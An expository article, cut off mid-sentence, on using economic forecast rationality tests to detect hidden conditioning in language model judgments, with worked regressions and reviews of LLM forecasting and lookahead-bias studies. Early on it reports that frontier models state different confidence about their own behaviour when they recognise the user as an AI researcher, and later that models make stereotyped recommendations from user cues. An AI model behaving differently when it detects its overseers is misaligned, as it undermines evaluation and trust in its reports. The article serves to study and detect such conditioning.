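# Forecast rationality tests for detecting hidden conditioning in AI judgments

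## Unbiasedness, efficiency and hidden conditioning

A forecast rationality test checks whether a forecaster properly used the available information. Economists developed these tests for people who predict output, prices and consumption. An analyst collects a series of forecasts, their outcomes and some facts the forecaster knew at the time, then checks whether any of those facts predicts the forecaster's errors. If one does, the forecaster misused it. The same method applies to language models that state probabilities, mark essays or answer questions. It can detect hidden conditioning, which is the undisclosed dependence of a judgment on a cue that has no bearing on the right answer, even when this dependence barely changes an accuracy score. A cue is any feature of the context, such as the user's name, whose influence an analyst wants to test.

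Suppose two people ask the same model, on the same afternoon, how likely a central bank is to cut its interest rate by June, and one gets 65% while the other gets 75%. When does that difference count as an error?

Gaps like this occur in ordinary use. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini enter benchmark questions in their own chat windows, and found that the same model could give markedly different responses to identical questions in different people's sessions. Some gaps have an innocent explanation. The second user may have pasted in the bank's latest statement, in which case 75% may be the better number. Or the model may give either figure to either person, because it samples its answers partly at random. Other gaps look harder to justify. Coding tools such as Claude Code place the user's email address in the model's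 context, and Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, report that frontier models can state lower confidence about their own behaviour when they recognise the user as a particular AI researcher. An email address carries no information about interest rates. If it is the only difference between the two conversations, and the gap is more than chance, then at least one of the users got the wrong number, because a given body of information supports only one best probability.

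### Errors that nothing known predicts

The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, where the outcome of a yes/no question is 1 or 0. For the user who got 75%, the error is 0.25 if the bank cuts and −0.75 if it doesn't. Good forecasters often make errors of that size, so any test has to average errors over many questions.

Unbiasedness means that forecast errors average zero. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, called it desirable but noted that it does not by itself imply accuracy. For example, a forecaster who always answers 50% is unbiased on any set of events of which half occur. A forecaster who runs too high in some conditions and too low in others may well pass a test for a zero mean, because the errors can offset one another. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) gives this caveat about its own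 use of the test.

Efficiency is a much stricter standard: nothing the forecaster knew when forecasting can predict the errors. The reason for holding a forecaster to it comes from squared loss. Write I for everything the forecaster knows, y for the outcome, and m for the conditional expectation of y given I. For a yes/no question m is just the probability of "yes" given what the forecaster knows. Now take any forecast f made from that information. Split y − f into (y − m) + (m − f), square it, and take the average given I:

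E[(y − f)² | I] = E[(y − m)² | I] + (m − f)²

The cross term drops out because y − m averages zero given I. The choice of forecast doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when f equals m. So the conditional expectation is the best forecast under squared loss.

The error of the conditional mean, y − m, averages zero given whatever the forecaster knows, so E[(y − m)W] = 0 for any known variable W. The tests rely on this property. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, state that a forecast is the conditional mean exactly when its error is orthogonal, in this sense, to every variable in the information set. If a forecast f differs from m, the forecaster could have worked out the gap m − f. The product of that gap and the error y − f averages (m − f)², which is positive, so the gap predicts the error.

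Squared loss matters to this argument, and Schmidt and colleagues study forecasters who may be aiming at some other target, such as a median or a quantile. The median of a yes/no outcome is normally 0 or 1, so a model that interpreted a request for a probability as a request for the likelier answer would look highly irrational even though it was answering the request as it interpreted it. A cautious forecaster who shades every risk upwards would also fail a test of unbiasedness. That shading need not interfere with a test for cues, though, because a model can shade its forecast for a given question by the same amount whoever is asking.

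### The regressions, on one example

Suppose a model forecasts equal numbers of events with true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. A coin toss decides whether each prompt includes a cue, such as an email address at a well-known firm. The model's forecasts would otherwise match the true probabilities, but it adds 5 percentage points when the address is present and subtracts 5 when it is absent.

| True probability | Cue | Forecast | Average error |
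|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | present | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 0.3 | absent | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| 0.7 | present | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| 0.7 | absent | 0.65 | +0.05 |

The errors average zero over all questions, so the model is unbiased. The distortion also barely changes the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes (lower is better). Without the distortion, the score would be 0.2100, since 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for both kinds of question. The distortion adds 0.05², or 0.0025, which raises the score to 0.2125. Anyone who compared models by their Brier scores would attribute that difference to chance.

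Mincer and Zarnowitz went beyond the mean by fitting a line through a plot of outcomes against forecasts. Their regression is

y = α + βf + v

where v is the residual. Rational forecasts give an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1, and the standard test takes the two together. The slope equals 1 + Cov(e, f)/Var(f), with e for the forecast error, so it departs from 1 whenever errors correlate with the forecasts themselves. A slope below 1 means that high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low. (The two economists reserved "efficient" for forecasts with a slope of 1. For forecasts that also use all available information they pointed to John Muth's term "rational".)

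A forecaster's errors can average close to zero and still be correlated with its forecasts. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had language models trade an asset worth 14 units and predict its price as they went. The models are now old. GPT-4o's predictions of the next price had a mean error of 0.04, the smallest of the six models, against 1.54 for human traders. Yet for most of the GPT-4o traders, the errors were correlated with the level of the forecast, so the forecast itself helped predict the error.

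In the worked example, the slope is 0.94 and the intercept is 0.03. The slope is the variance of the true probabilities (0.0400) divided by the variance of the forecasts (0.0425), which includes the cue's contribution. This slight extra spread is the only trace of the cue in the regression, and an analyst would most likely read it as mild overconfidence. The example also shows that the joint hypothesis is stricter than unbiasedness. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* cites Holden and Peel (1990) for the point that an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 are sufficient for unbiasedness. They are not necessary, because this model's errors average zero even though its intercept and slope differ from those values.

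Mincer and Zarnowitz also split the mean squared error into parts, and the split explains why their regression does so poorly against a cue. One part comes from bias, one from a slope other than 1, and the rest is residual:

E(e²) = [E(e)]² + (1 − β)²Var(f) + Var(v)

In the example, the three parts are 0, about 0.00015 and about 0.21235. Using the cue raises the model's Brier score by 0.0025, and correcting its forecasts along the fitted line would remove about 0.00015 of that. The other 94% is in the residual, where it looks like random error.

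For yes/no outcomes a straight line has an awkward feature, since it can turn a probability into something that isn't one. With an intercept of −0.1 and a slope of 1.2, a forecast of 0.95 "corrects" to 1.04. The statistician David Cox published a logistic version in 1958, which Berger and Schmid (2020), in *Assessing the Calibration of Subdistribution Hazard Models in Discrete Time*, set out and extend. It replaces probabilities with log-odds, so that logit(p) means log(p/(1 − p)):

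logit Pr(y = 1) = a + b · logit(f)

Again the target is an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A positive intercept means the forecasts are too low, and a negative one means they are too high. A slope between 0 and 1 means the forecasts vary too much, and a slope above 1 means they vary too little. A negative slope means forecasts and outcomes tend to move in opposite directions. Berger and Schmid recommend a joint test of a = 0 and b = 1, then a test of the intercept with the slope held at 1, and a test of the slope with the intercept left free.

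Medical statisticians routinely use these two numbers to check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe a model for coronary artery disease that had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 on 4,888 new patients, which means its risk estimates were too high overall and too extreme. The biased model in the worked example would get an intercept of 0 and a slope of about 0.92, which most clinicians would consider very good.

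Van Calster and colleagues warn that good values here do not guarantee good calibration. Good calibration, in turn, does not rule out a cue effect. Suppose the true probabilities were spread evenly over a wide range instead of being only 0.3 or 0.7. Half of the 50% forecasts would then come from a true 45% with the cue present, and half from a true 55% with it absent. Events forecast at 50% would happen 50% of the time, and forecasts would also match observed frequencies throughout the middle of the range. The model would still lack what Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration, where the stated risk is right for every combination of the predictors. They regard strong calibration as utopian for a whole model, but it is quite testable for one chosen cue.

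The test is the error regression, a regression of forecast errors on a piece of information:

e = γ₀ + γ₁c + u

Here c is 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent, and u is the residual. If the forecasts are efficient, the slope γ₁ is 0. Because c is binary, the slope equals the average error with the cue minus the average error without it, which in the example is −0.05 − 0.05 = −0.10. The error is the outcome minus the forecast, so this negative slope means the model's forecasts are ten percentage points higher, relative to the outcomes, when the address is in the prompt. The distortion changed the Brier score by about 1%, but including the cue in the regression recovers its full size and direction from the same data.

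Economists usually put the forecast and the extra information into the same regression. *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (2024) regresses errors on the forecast and on other variables that the forecasters could have used, such as the latest figure from another survey of professionals. The paper calls forecasts unbiased if the constant and the coefficient on the forecast are both zero, and efficiency also requires zero coefficients on the added variables. In a simulation, *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) generates outcomes that depend on a variable the forecasts omit, but tunes the forecasts to satisfy the basic Mincer–Zarnowitz condition. The regression can detect the fault once the missing variable is added. Hidden conditioning differs in that the forecaster gives weight to a useless variable rather than neglecting a useful one, but it also leaves errors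 that the variable predicts.

### How the outcome cancels

All these regressions need outcomes, which arrive late and are noisy. The outcome of an event with a probability of 0.3 has a standard deviation of 0.46, more than four times the ten-point effect in the example.

A paired design avoids the problem. Put the same question to the model twice, once with the cue and once without, and call the forecasts f₁ and f₀. The bank will cut or not cut regardless of which prompt the model saw, so the same y enters both errors:

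e₁ − e₀ = (y − f₁) − (y − f₀) = −(f₁ − f₀)

The outcome cancels out when one error is subtracted from the other, so the difference in errors is minus the difference in forecasts. In the example, the difference in errors is −0.10 for every pair, exactly the slope of the error regression, and the analyst can calculate it as soon as the model answers. The average of f₁ − f₀ over many questions is the cue effect. Real models' answers also vary without any cue, so the analyst must first establish how large a gap chance alone would produce.

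The forecasts alone even put a figure on part of the harm. Let d be the gap between the two forecasts and p the true probability, whatever it is. Then

½[(f₁ − p)² + (f₀ − p)²] = (f̄ − p)² + d²/4

where f̄ is the midpoint of f₁ and f₀. Someone who always reported the midpoint would beat the model's Brier score by d²/4 in expectation, without knowing p. For a ten-point gap that is 0.0025. In the example it is all of the avoidable loss, because there the truth happens to lie midway.

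One model gives a probability of 0.30 without a cue and 0.40 with it. Another gives 0.20 without the cue and 0.30 with it. The cue effect is the same for both, but if the true probability is 0.30, the cue makes the first model's forecast wrong and corrects the second's. The paired design shows that at least one answer in each pair is wrong, but outcomes are needed to tell which. It also can't detect an error that both answers share.

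The question must also mean the same thing in both prompts. "Will the bank cut by June?" does, but "Will my loan application succeed?" does not, because changing the description of the user changes whose application it is. The two forecasts are then about different outcomes, which do not cancel.

An analyst who can ask each question only once can still toss a coin to decide which prompts carry the cue. Write ȳ₁ and f̄₁ for the average outcome and forecast with the cue, and ȳ₀ and f̄₀ for the averages without it. The slope of the error regression is then

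γ₁ = (ȳ₁ − ȳ₀) − (f̄₁ − f̄₀)

Random assignment makes the first bracket zero in expectation, because the coin flip is independent of the events. The identity therefore holds on average, but no longer for each question. In any finite sample the first bracket only adds noise, so the analyst does better to drop it and compare the forecasts directly.

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, ran an experiment with a randomised cue and a known right answer. Two urns hold red and blue chips in mirrored proportions, and a model has to judge which urn a chip came from. It sees one chip itself and gets a report about another from a simulated participant, who tells the truth 80% of the time, although the prompt does not give that figure. Only the prompt's description of the participant varies, and it is chosen at random from 22 options.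 The model states how reliable it thinks the participant is, and Bayes' rule then determines how much the report should change its estimate. If one urn is 70% red and the other 70% blue, a report of "red" with reliability 0.8 should raise the probability of the mostly red urn from a prior of 50% to 62%, while a report with reliability 0.5 should leave it unchanged.

The models often stated a reliability of exactly 0.5, which amounts to discarding the report, and how often they did so depended on how the participant was described. In the configuration with the widest gap, the model discarded the report in 46% of sessions with a Black-described participant and 9% with a white-described one. Arnold and colleagues did not run an error regression, but their design allows one, with 0.8 minus the stated reliability regressed on the description. The slope could mislead, however, because when the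 models did assess Black-described participants, they rated them as slightly *more* reliable, which narrows the gap between the averages. For example, a model might discard one participant's reports 10% of the time and otherwise state a reliability of 0.70, and discard another's 40% of the time and otherwise state 0.80. Both participants would average 0.68, so the error regression would give a slope of zero, and the analyst would have to regress the discarding itself on the description to detect the difference.

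### Cues that users bring with them

In logs of real conversations, descriptions of users are not randomly assigned. People with a corporate email address ask different questions from people without one, and the events they ask about may happen more or less often. Arnold and colleagues say they ran their experiment partly because people with different descriptions tend to bring different kinds of information, so a description is never fully neutral outside the laboratory.

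The first bracket in the formula for γ₁ is then no longer zero. Suppose the forecasts in a log average ten points higher for users with a corporate address. If those users mostly ask about projects they know to be on track, and the events happen ten points more often, the slope is 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 and the forecasts are efficient with respect to the address. If the events happen equally often in both groups, the slope is −0.10, as in the worked example. If they happen four points more often, the slope is −0.06, because the evidence supports four points of the gap and the other six are excess. The forecasts are identical in all three cases, so only data on outcomes can separate the justified part of the dependence from the rest.

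For many uses of a chatbot, outcome data hardly exist. A recommendation, for example, can be checked against an outcome only if someone records whether the user was satisfied with it. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) found that models made racially stereotypical recommendations both when users stated their identity and when they only revealed it through implicit cues. They add that bias can be difficult to distinguish in practice from personalisation, which users often want.

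Outcome data can't always show whether a model used a trait, or whether using it was fair. A model might be overconfident about product launches regardless of who asks. If people with corporate addresses ask about launches more often than others do, the address will predict the model's errors even though the model didn't use it. The slope is real, and a forecaster who knew the address could have used it to do better, so the forecasts are inefficient, but there is no hidden conditioning. To distinguish the two, the analyst has to return to the paired design and compare the model's forecasts with and without the address. A slope of zero doesn't prove fairness either, because a model may use a trait that does predict outcomes and so pass the test, even though using that trait is illegal or unfair.

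Rationality tests can miss cues that the analyst didn't think to include. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, distinguish partial optimality, where some chosen part of the available information doesn't predict the errors, from full optimality, where none of it does. They point out that no test can establish full optimality; an analyst can only keep adding variables. If one variable doesn't predict the errors, another still might. In the trading experiment of Henning and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had by far the largest average error in predicting the next price, and most of its traders' errors correlated with their forecasts. Yet its errors depended on the previous round's error least often of the six models, so an analyst who had run only that test would have ranked it the most rational. Similarly, regressing the ten-point model's errors on the length of the user's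 question or the hour of the day gives a slope of zero, because the coin toss that adds the address is unrelated to either.

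## Economic forecasts by people and by language models

In the 1950s economists usually assumed that people forecast by a fixed rule, such as moving last year's forecast part of the way towards last year's outcome. John Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, objected that people using such a rule can keep making the same mistake even when they could profit by correcting it. He proposed that expectations match, on average, the predictions of the relevant economic theory. This hypothesis is testable because it implies that nothing people knew when forecasting predicts their errors. The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression tests whether one such piece of information, the forecast itself, predicts the errors.

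William Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, studied how forecasters revise their forecasts. Institutions often forecast the same event several times, for example by updating their forecast of next year's growth every few months. If they use all the news as it arrives, one revision should not predict the next (the martingale property). Nordhaus found that upward revisions tended to follow upward ones, which suggests that forecasters responded to news slowly.

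Michael Keane and David Runkle (1990) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*. They tested individual professionals' forecasts rather than the survey average, and compared them with the first published figures because no forecaster could have known how statisticians would later revise them. They also allowed for surprises that affect everyone at once. If an oil shock makes fifty forecasters wrong in the same quarter, their errors are closer to one observation than to fifty. With these corrections, Keane and Runkle could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were rational. The point about shared surprises also applies when an analyst asks ten language models about one interest rate decision.

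### Errors regressed on revisions

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, regressed forecast errors on forecast revisions. Write F_t x for the forecast of x made at time t, and F_{t−1} x for the previous forecast of the same quantity:

x − F_t x = a + b(F_t x − F_{t−1} x) + v

The left side is the error and the bracket on the right is the revision. Suppose a is 0 and a forecaster raises the probability of a rate cut from 60% to 70%. If b is 0.5, events like this one happen 75% of the time, so the forecaster should have raised it further. A positive slope b therefore means underreaction. If b is −0.5, they happen 65% of the time, so the forecaster raised it too far, which is overreaction. When a is 0, the right revision is 1 + b times the actual one.

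Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated a slope of about 1.2 for the average inflation forecast in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll. Taken at face value, that slope means the average forecast moved less than half as far as it should have.

That doesn't make any of the professionals irrational. Suppose inflation shifts by an amount that nobody observes directly, and each forecaster has a private estimate of it whose noise is as variable as the shift itself. A rational forecaster then moves half as far as the estimate suggests. Across a large group the noise cancels out, so the average forecast moves halfway, the remaining error equals the revision, and the slope is 1. Yet no individual's revision predicts that individual's error. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) states that a slope of zero requires both full information and rationality for the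 consensus, but only rationality for an individual.

Individual forecasts often give the opposite sign. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to 22 macroeconomic and financial series. *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) summarises the result: the slope for individual professionals was generally negative, and more so for series with little persistence, where a high value in one period does little to predict a high value in the next. But the sign varies with the data, and when Afrouzi and colleagues ran the regression on stock analysts' sales forecasts, most firms showed underreaction. *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* (Angeletos, Huo and Sastry, 2020) finds that expectations underreact to business-cycle shocks at first and overshoot later, so the result also depends on how long after a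 shock one measures it.

The estimates for averages also vary more than the 1.2 suggests. Bybee (2023), in *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*, finds that errors in the professional survey's average correlate positively with revisions for eight of eleven series, but the correlation is clearly different from zero only for housing starts (0.37) and the three-month Treasury bill rate (0.35). For unemployment it is −0.27, which would mean overreaction, but that anomaly disappears when Bybee ends the sample before the pandemic.

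Afrouzi and colleagues point out another, mechanical problem. The current forecast appears on both sides of the equation, so random noise that makes it too high raises the revision and lowers the error. This turns the slope negative even without overreaction to news. For otherwise perfect forecasts, the slope equals minus the share of the revisions' variance that comes from noise in the current forecast. If a model's answers scattered around the best probability with a standard deviation of 5 points, and its revisions had a standard deviation of 10, the slope would be −25/100, or −0.25. Averaging many answers to each prompt would shrink this effect, because it reduces the scatter and keeps the response to the news.

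### When a rational forecaster fails the test

Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro (1986) showed in *Do We Reject Too Often?* that economists reject true hypotheses too often when the regressor is persistent. Suppose that forecast errors are pure chance, and that every positive surprise also raises the interest rate for years. In a sample of 40 quarters, a large positive surprise in quarter 10 raises the rate in the remaining 30 quarters, which raises the sample average. The rates in the early quarters are then low relative to that average, so a low rate appears to have preceded a positive error. The estimated slope is negative on average, although the true slope is zero. In the worst case, the regressor is a random walk, a series that changes by a random step each period, and the forecast errors are those same steps. A test that should reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time then rejects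 it about a quarter of the time.

Persistence causes this problem only if the errors also affect later values of the regressor. A cue assigned by a new coin toss for each prompt doesn't persist, and earlier errors can't affect it. A user's satisfaction with the conversation so far might well carry over from one prompt to the next and depend on earlier errors.

Graham Elliott, Ivana Komunjer and Allan Timmermann (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, dealt with forecasters who dislike one kind of error more than the other. Suppose inflation will be 1% or 3% with equal probability, and that the penalty is the squared error, tripled if the forecast is too low. The forecaster then chooses f to minimise

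½ · 3(3 − f)² + ½ · (f − 1)²

and the answer is 2.5%, although the mean is 2%. The errors average −0.5 points, and a test for unbiasedness rejects a forecaster who has done exactly what the penalty called for. Now let the two possible values be 0% and 4%. The mean is still 2%, but the best forecast rises to 3%. Anything that predicts uncertainty will therefore predict this forecaster's errors, so the error regression fails as well.

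Elliott and colleagues estimated a forecaster's loss function instead of assuming one, as is usual. They calculated how unequal the penalties for over- and under-prediction would have to be to make the forecasts rational, then tested whether any predictable error remained. Allowing for unequal penalties could change whether government deficit forecasts by the International Monetary Fund and the OECD were judged rational. A forecaster who fails a test that assumes squared loss may therefore have misused information or may have been minimising a different loss. The second explanation is hard to dismiss for a language model, because prompts seldom specify a loss and nobody knows which one training has instilled.

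### The same regressions with language models

Bybee mainly studied GPT-3.5, an old model. He gave it 300 *Wall Street Journal* headlines for each month from 1984 to 2021, and it predicted whether each headline's news would raise or lower a given economic series. Bybee combined the answers into an index. When he regressed the professionals' errors on this index, the pooled correlation was 0.14, with a t-statistic of 2.39. He concludes that the model's expectations match the professionals' underreaction. But the regression uses only the professionals' errors, so it does not test whether GPT-3.5 underreacted. It shows that the professionals left some of the news in the headlines unused, unless the model had already learned the outcomes in training.

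To test a model's own reactions, it helps to have a series whose best forecast is known. Afrouzi and colleagues had built an experiment of this kind for people, which a journal published in 2023. A computer generates each series by the rule

x_{t+1} = ρx_t + ε

where ρ is the persistence and ε is a random shock with mean 0 and standard deviation 20. At a persistence of 0 the series is pure noise around zero, and at 1 it is a random walk. The experimenters recruited 207 people online and assigned each of them at random to a persistence of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Participants saw 40 past values on a graph and then forecast the next two values in each of 40 rounds. Everyone thus forecast each value twice, first from two steps away and then from one, which gives a revision.

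The best one-step forecast is ρx_t, so Afrouzi and colleagues preferred a simpler regression to the one on revisions. They regressed the forecast on the latest value and called the slope the implied persistence. This is equivalent to regressing the forecast error on the latest value, which gives a slope equal to the true persistence minus the implied one. Noise in the forecasts doesn't bias the implied persistence. When the series was pure noise, the implied persistence was 0.45, so participants treated almost half of a random fluctuation as lasting. For a random walk it was 0.99, close to the true value of 1.

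Having only 40 values from which to learn ρ explains little of the overreaction. When Afrouzi and colleagues estimated the rule statistically from the values that participants had seen, the resulting forecasts were close to the ideal ones. Telling MIT students of electrical engineering and computer science what kind of process they were facing did not reduce the overreaction. It shrank when a red line was drawn at zero, or when participants had to click on the value from ten periods earlier before forecasting. Afrouzi and colleagues infer that the latest value dominates people's forecasts because it comes to mind most easily.

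In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave the task to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and regressed its errors on its revisions. The slope was negative and significant at the 1% level at all six levels of persistence. Telling the model in the prompt that it was a sophisticated rational investor had almost no effect. Adding a paragraph that defined extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it helped somewhat, mostly for the more persistent series.

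| True persistence | People: implied persistence | Qwen3-32B: slope on revisions | Slope with warning | Slope after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | −0.456 | −0.438 | −0.073 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | −0.448 | −0.344 | −0.059 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | −0.365 | −0.286 | −0.068 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | −0.362 | −0.224 | −0.045 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | −0.315 | −0.155 | −0.003 |
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.260 | −0.150 | −0.027 |

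In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment on other models and got a different result. The one-step forecasts of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied a persistence close to the true one at every level. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Bini and colleagues class as smaller models, showed the human pattern. All six models are now several generations old.

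Model size is the obvious explanation, and Qwen3-32B would fit among the smaller models, but the two studies also differ in many other ways. Bini and colleagues showed the models a chart, as Afrouzi and colleagues had done with people, and kept earlier charts and forecasts in the conversation. Gao and colleagues supplied the past values as text. They also asked for the predicted *change* rather than the next value, which could matter a lot. A model that answers "no change" is forecasting that the latest value will persist, which is correct for a random walk but a large overreaction for pure noise.

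The statistic differs too. At a persistence of 0, a forecaster who always repeated the latest value would get a slope on revisions of −0.5. One who wrote down unrelated random numbers with the same spread as Qwen's forecasts, whose standard deviations were 18.9 one step ahead and 21.2 two steps ahead, would get −0.44. Qwen's slope was −0.456, so it could have been overreacting to the latest value or producing numbers unrelated to it. Gao and colleagues set the model to pick its most likely answer each time, which removes most of the randomness of sampling, but a model can still respond erratically to different strings of digits. The right answer is always 0, so both kinds of forecast are bad, but only the first is overreaction to the latest value. Implied persistence would distinguish them, since it would be about 1 for the forecaster who repeats the latest value and about 0 for the one who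 writes random numbers. It would take little work to calculate it from Gao and colleagues' existing forecasts and to test one model on both versions of the task. Until someone does that, the disagreement is weak evidence about whether larger models are more rational.

Even the large models were not consistently rational. Their forecasts five steps ahead implied too much persistence, as people's do. Their forecasts one step ahead also got worse when Bini and colleagues told them what kind of process had generated the series. The same information had made no difference to the MIT students' forecasts.

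### Training the overreaction away

Since prompts did not remove the bias, Gao and colleagues tried fine-tuning. They generated 128 new series for each level of persistence and fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 examples in which the target was the best forecast rather than the actual next value. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training for the whole study cost a few hundred dollars. On series not used in training, the slope was no longer significantly different from zero at any level of persistence.

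The one-step forecasts improved a great deal after fine-tuning. For pure noise, the expected squared error is the variance of the shocks, 400, plus the mean squared distance of the forecasts from zero. The spread of the forecasts implies an expected squared error of about 757 before fine-tuning and about 416 after.

The slope near zero is weaker evidence. At the three lowest levels of persistence, the fine-tuned model's two-step forecasts still averaged about 6, when they should have averaged roughly 0, and at persistence 0 their standard deviation was 12. Most of each revision therefore came from replacing a poor earlier forecast, and that variation pulled the slope towards zero. If the two-step forecasts had been perfect, the small scatter in the one-step forecasts would have produced a slope of −1. Afrouzi and colleagues had warned that the regression becomes unreliable for series like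 these, because a nearly rational forecaster hardly revises at all.

### Markets, share prices and known processes

In the trading experiment of Henning and colleagues, the best model differed by test. GPT-4o did best on average error, GPT-3.5 did best on autocorrelation, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors were the least correlated with its forecasts. GPT-4o's mean error was close to zero for the current round but −2.05 for prices ten rounds ahead, compared with −0.38 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at that horizon.

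Several features of the experiment make these results hard to interpret. The agents earned a reward for any forecast within 2.5 units of the price, and nothing otherwise. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the price will be 14 and a 40% chance that a bubble will push it to 24. Forecasting the mean, 18, would never earn the reward, but forecasting 14 would earn it 60% of the time. An agent that maximised its earnings would therefore fail a test for unbiasedness. Each test also used only one agent's 30 rounds, during which prices were persistent, so the problem that Mankiw and Shapiro described could account for some of the correlations between errors and forecasts. Finally, forecasts made ten rounds ahead in neighbouring rounds share most of the same surprises, which makes a simple t-test reject too often.

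The traders also set the prices they were forecasting, and each single-model market contained twenty copies of one model. If all twenty copies expect a price of 16 and bid accordingly, the price may well be 16. Accurate forecasts in such a market can reflect agreement among the copies rather than good judgment.

Official statistics avoid that circularity, but they arrive slowly. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) scored real-time forecasts by four language-model agents against US data releases. On inflation, none of the agents beat the consensus of professional forecasters, which was within 0.1 percentage points for four of the five monthly consumer price releases. Five observations are far too few for any of the regressions above.

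Share prices provide many observations, but the best possible forecast is not known. In a second exercise, Gao and colleagues collected 51,724 forecasts from Qwen3-32B, which predicted next month's return for companies in the S&P 500 index from their last twelve monthly returns, without names or dates. After a share rose 10% in a month, the model's forecast was 3.9 percentage points higher than after a flat month, while actual returns were about half a point lower. Gao and colleagues do not regress the forecast errors on last month's return, but subtracting their coefficient for forecasts from their coefficient for actual returns gives the slope, −0.048 − 0.394 = −0.44.

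This time Gao and colleagues had to fine-tune on actual returns, which are mostly noise. Afterwards the model expected reversals instead of trends, and rather too strongly, since the same subtraction gives a slope of +0.07. The Mincer–Zarnowitz slope, calculated within firms and months, rose from −0.074 to 0.136, still far from 1. The average forecast got worse, rising from 1.1% a month, which matched the average return, to 2.9%. Fine-tuning corrected the extrapolation they were looking for, but the resulting forecasts fail the older tests.

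The sentence about being a sophisticated rational investor also acts as a kind of cue. It carries no information about any company, but it raised the weight on last month's return from 0.394 to 0.430. That adds about 0.4 points to the forecast after a 10% rise and subtracts as much after a 10% fall. Over a mix of good and bad months, these changes could cancel out, making the cue's average effect zero. To detect such a cue, an analyst has to let its effect vary with the evidence by adding the product of the cue and last month's return to the regression.

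With an artificial series, the experimenter knows what the forecaster knew, how the outcomes arise and what the reward is. Afrouzi and colleagues say that researchers cannot observe these three things in survey data. The experimenter can also generate as many independent series as the test needs, and a model cannot have memorised random numbers generated after its training. Most importantly, the best forecast m is known, so the analyst can remove the luck, y − m, from the error and regress only the forecaster's mistake, m − f.

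Chen and Glasserman (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?*, did this with a simulated limit order book, the list of unfilled orders to buy and sell an asset. They used small transformers trained from scratch on the simulation, not chat models. By construction, the current state of the book contains everything relevant to the next event, so the book's history doesn't help predict it. For four types of order and three horizons, they regressed the gap between the model's forecast and the true expectation on features of the current book and of its history.

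In eight of the twelve regressions for one model, at least one of six history features was significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about three such regressions if the tests were independent, and Chen and Glasserman report that many features stay significant after a stricter correction for multiple tests. For example, the model underestimated the chance of more buy orders after a run of them. The training data did not cause these errors, since a simple table of how often each event followed each state in similar data reproduced the true probabilities almost exactly. The model produced valid sequences of orders 98.5% of the time.

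## Forecasts that draw on memorised outcomes

A model could have memorised real economic history, unlike the simulated series in the previous section. A researcher can give a model the news of October 2008, ask for a forecast of the following year and score the answer at once, but the model's training data probably include accounts of 2009. Lookahead bias, the use of information from after the forecast date, can therefore come from the model's memory even when the prompt contains only old news.

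### Why memory makes forecasts look good

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, which they revised in June 2026, write down a simple model of the problem. They are the economists who trained Qwen3-32B to stop extrapolating. As before, m is the best forecast from what was known at the time, and the outcome y is m plus a surprise ε. A contaminated forecast is

f = m + γLε

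where L, between 0 and 1, is how much of the outcome the model has memorised, and γ is how strongly that memory enters its forecasts. The forecast error is then (1 − γL)ε. A genuine surprise is unrelated to anything known beforehand, and so is a shrunken one. Regressing these errors on past information therefore gives a slope of zero.

The mean squared error falls to (1 − γL)² times its original value. Unlike the email address in the first section, which made forecasts slightly worse, memory improves them, so an analyst who looked only for lost accuracy would conclude that the model was an excellent forecaster.

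Memory changes the slope of the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression in a misleading way. Suppose the memory-free forecast m has a variance of 1, the surprises have a variance of 9, and a fifth of each surprise leaks into the forecast. The mean squared error drops from 9 to 5.76, and the slope rises from 1 to (1 + 0.2 × 9)/(1 + 0.04 × 9), or about 2.06. A slope above 1 normally means that forecasts vary too little, so the analyst would probably conclude that the forecaster was too cautious.

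### Measuring recall

To separate memory from caution, the analyst needs to know where the model has memories to use. Gao and colleagues ask the model whether a company's share price went up or down on a given date, and allow it to answer "unknown". The prompt contains the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date, but no news. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the recall measure is

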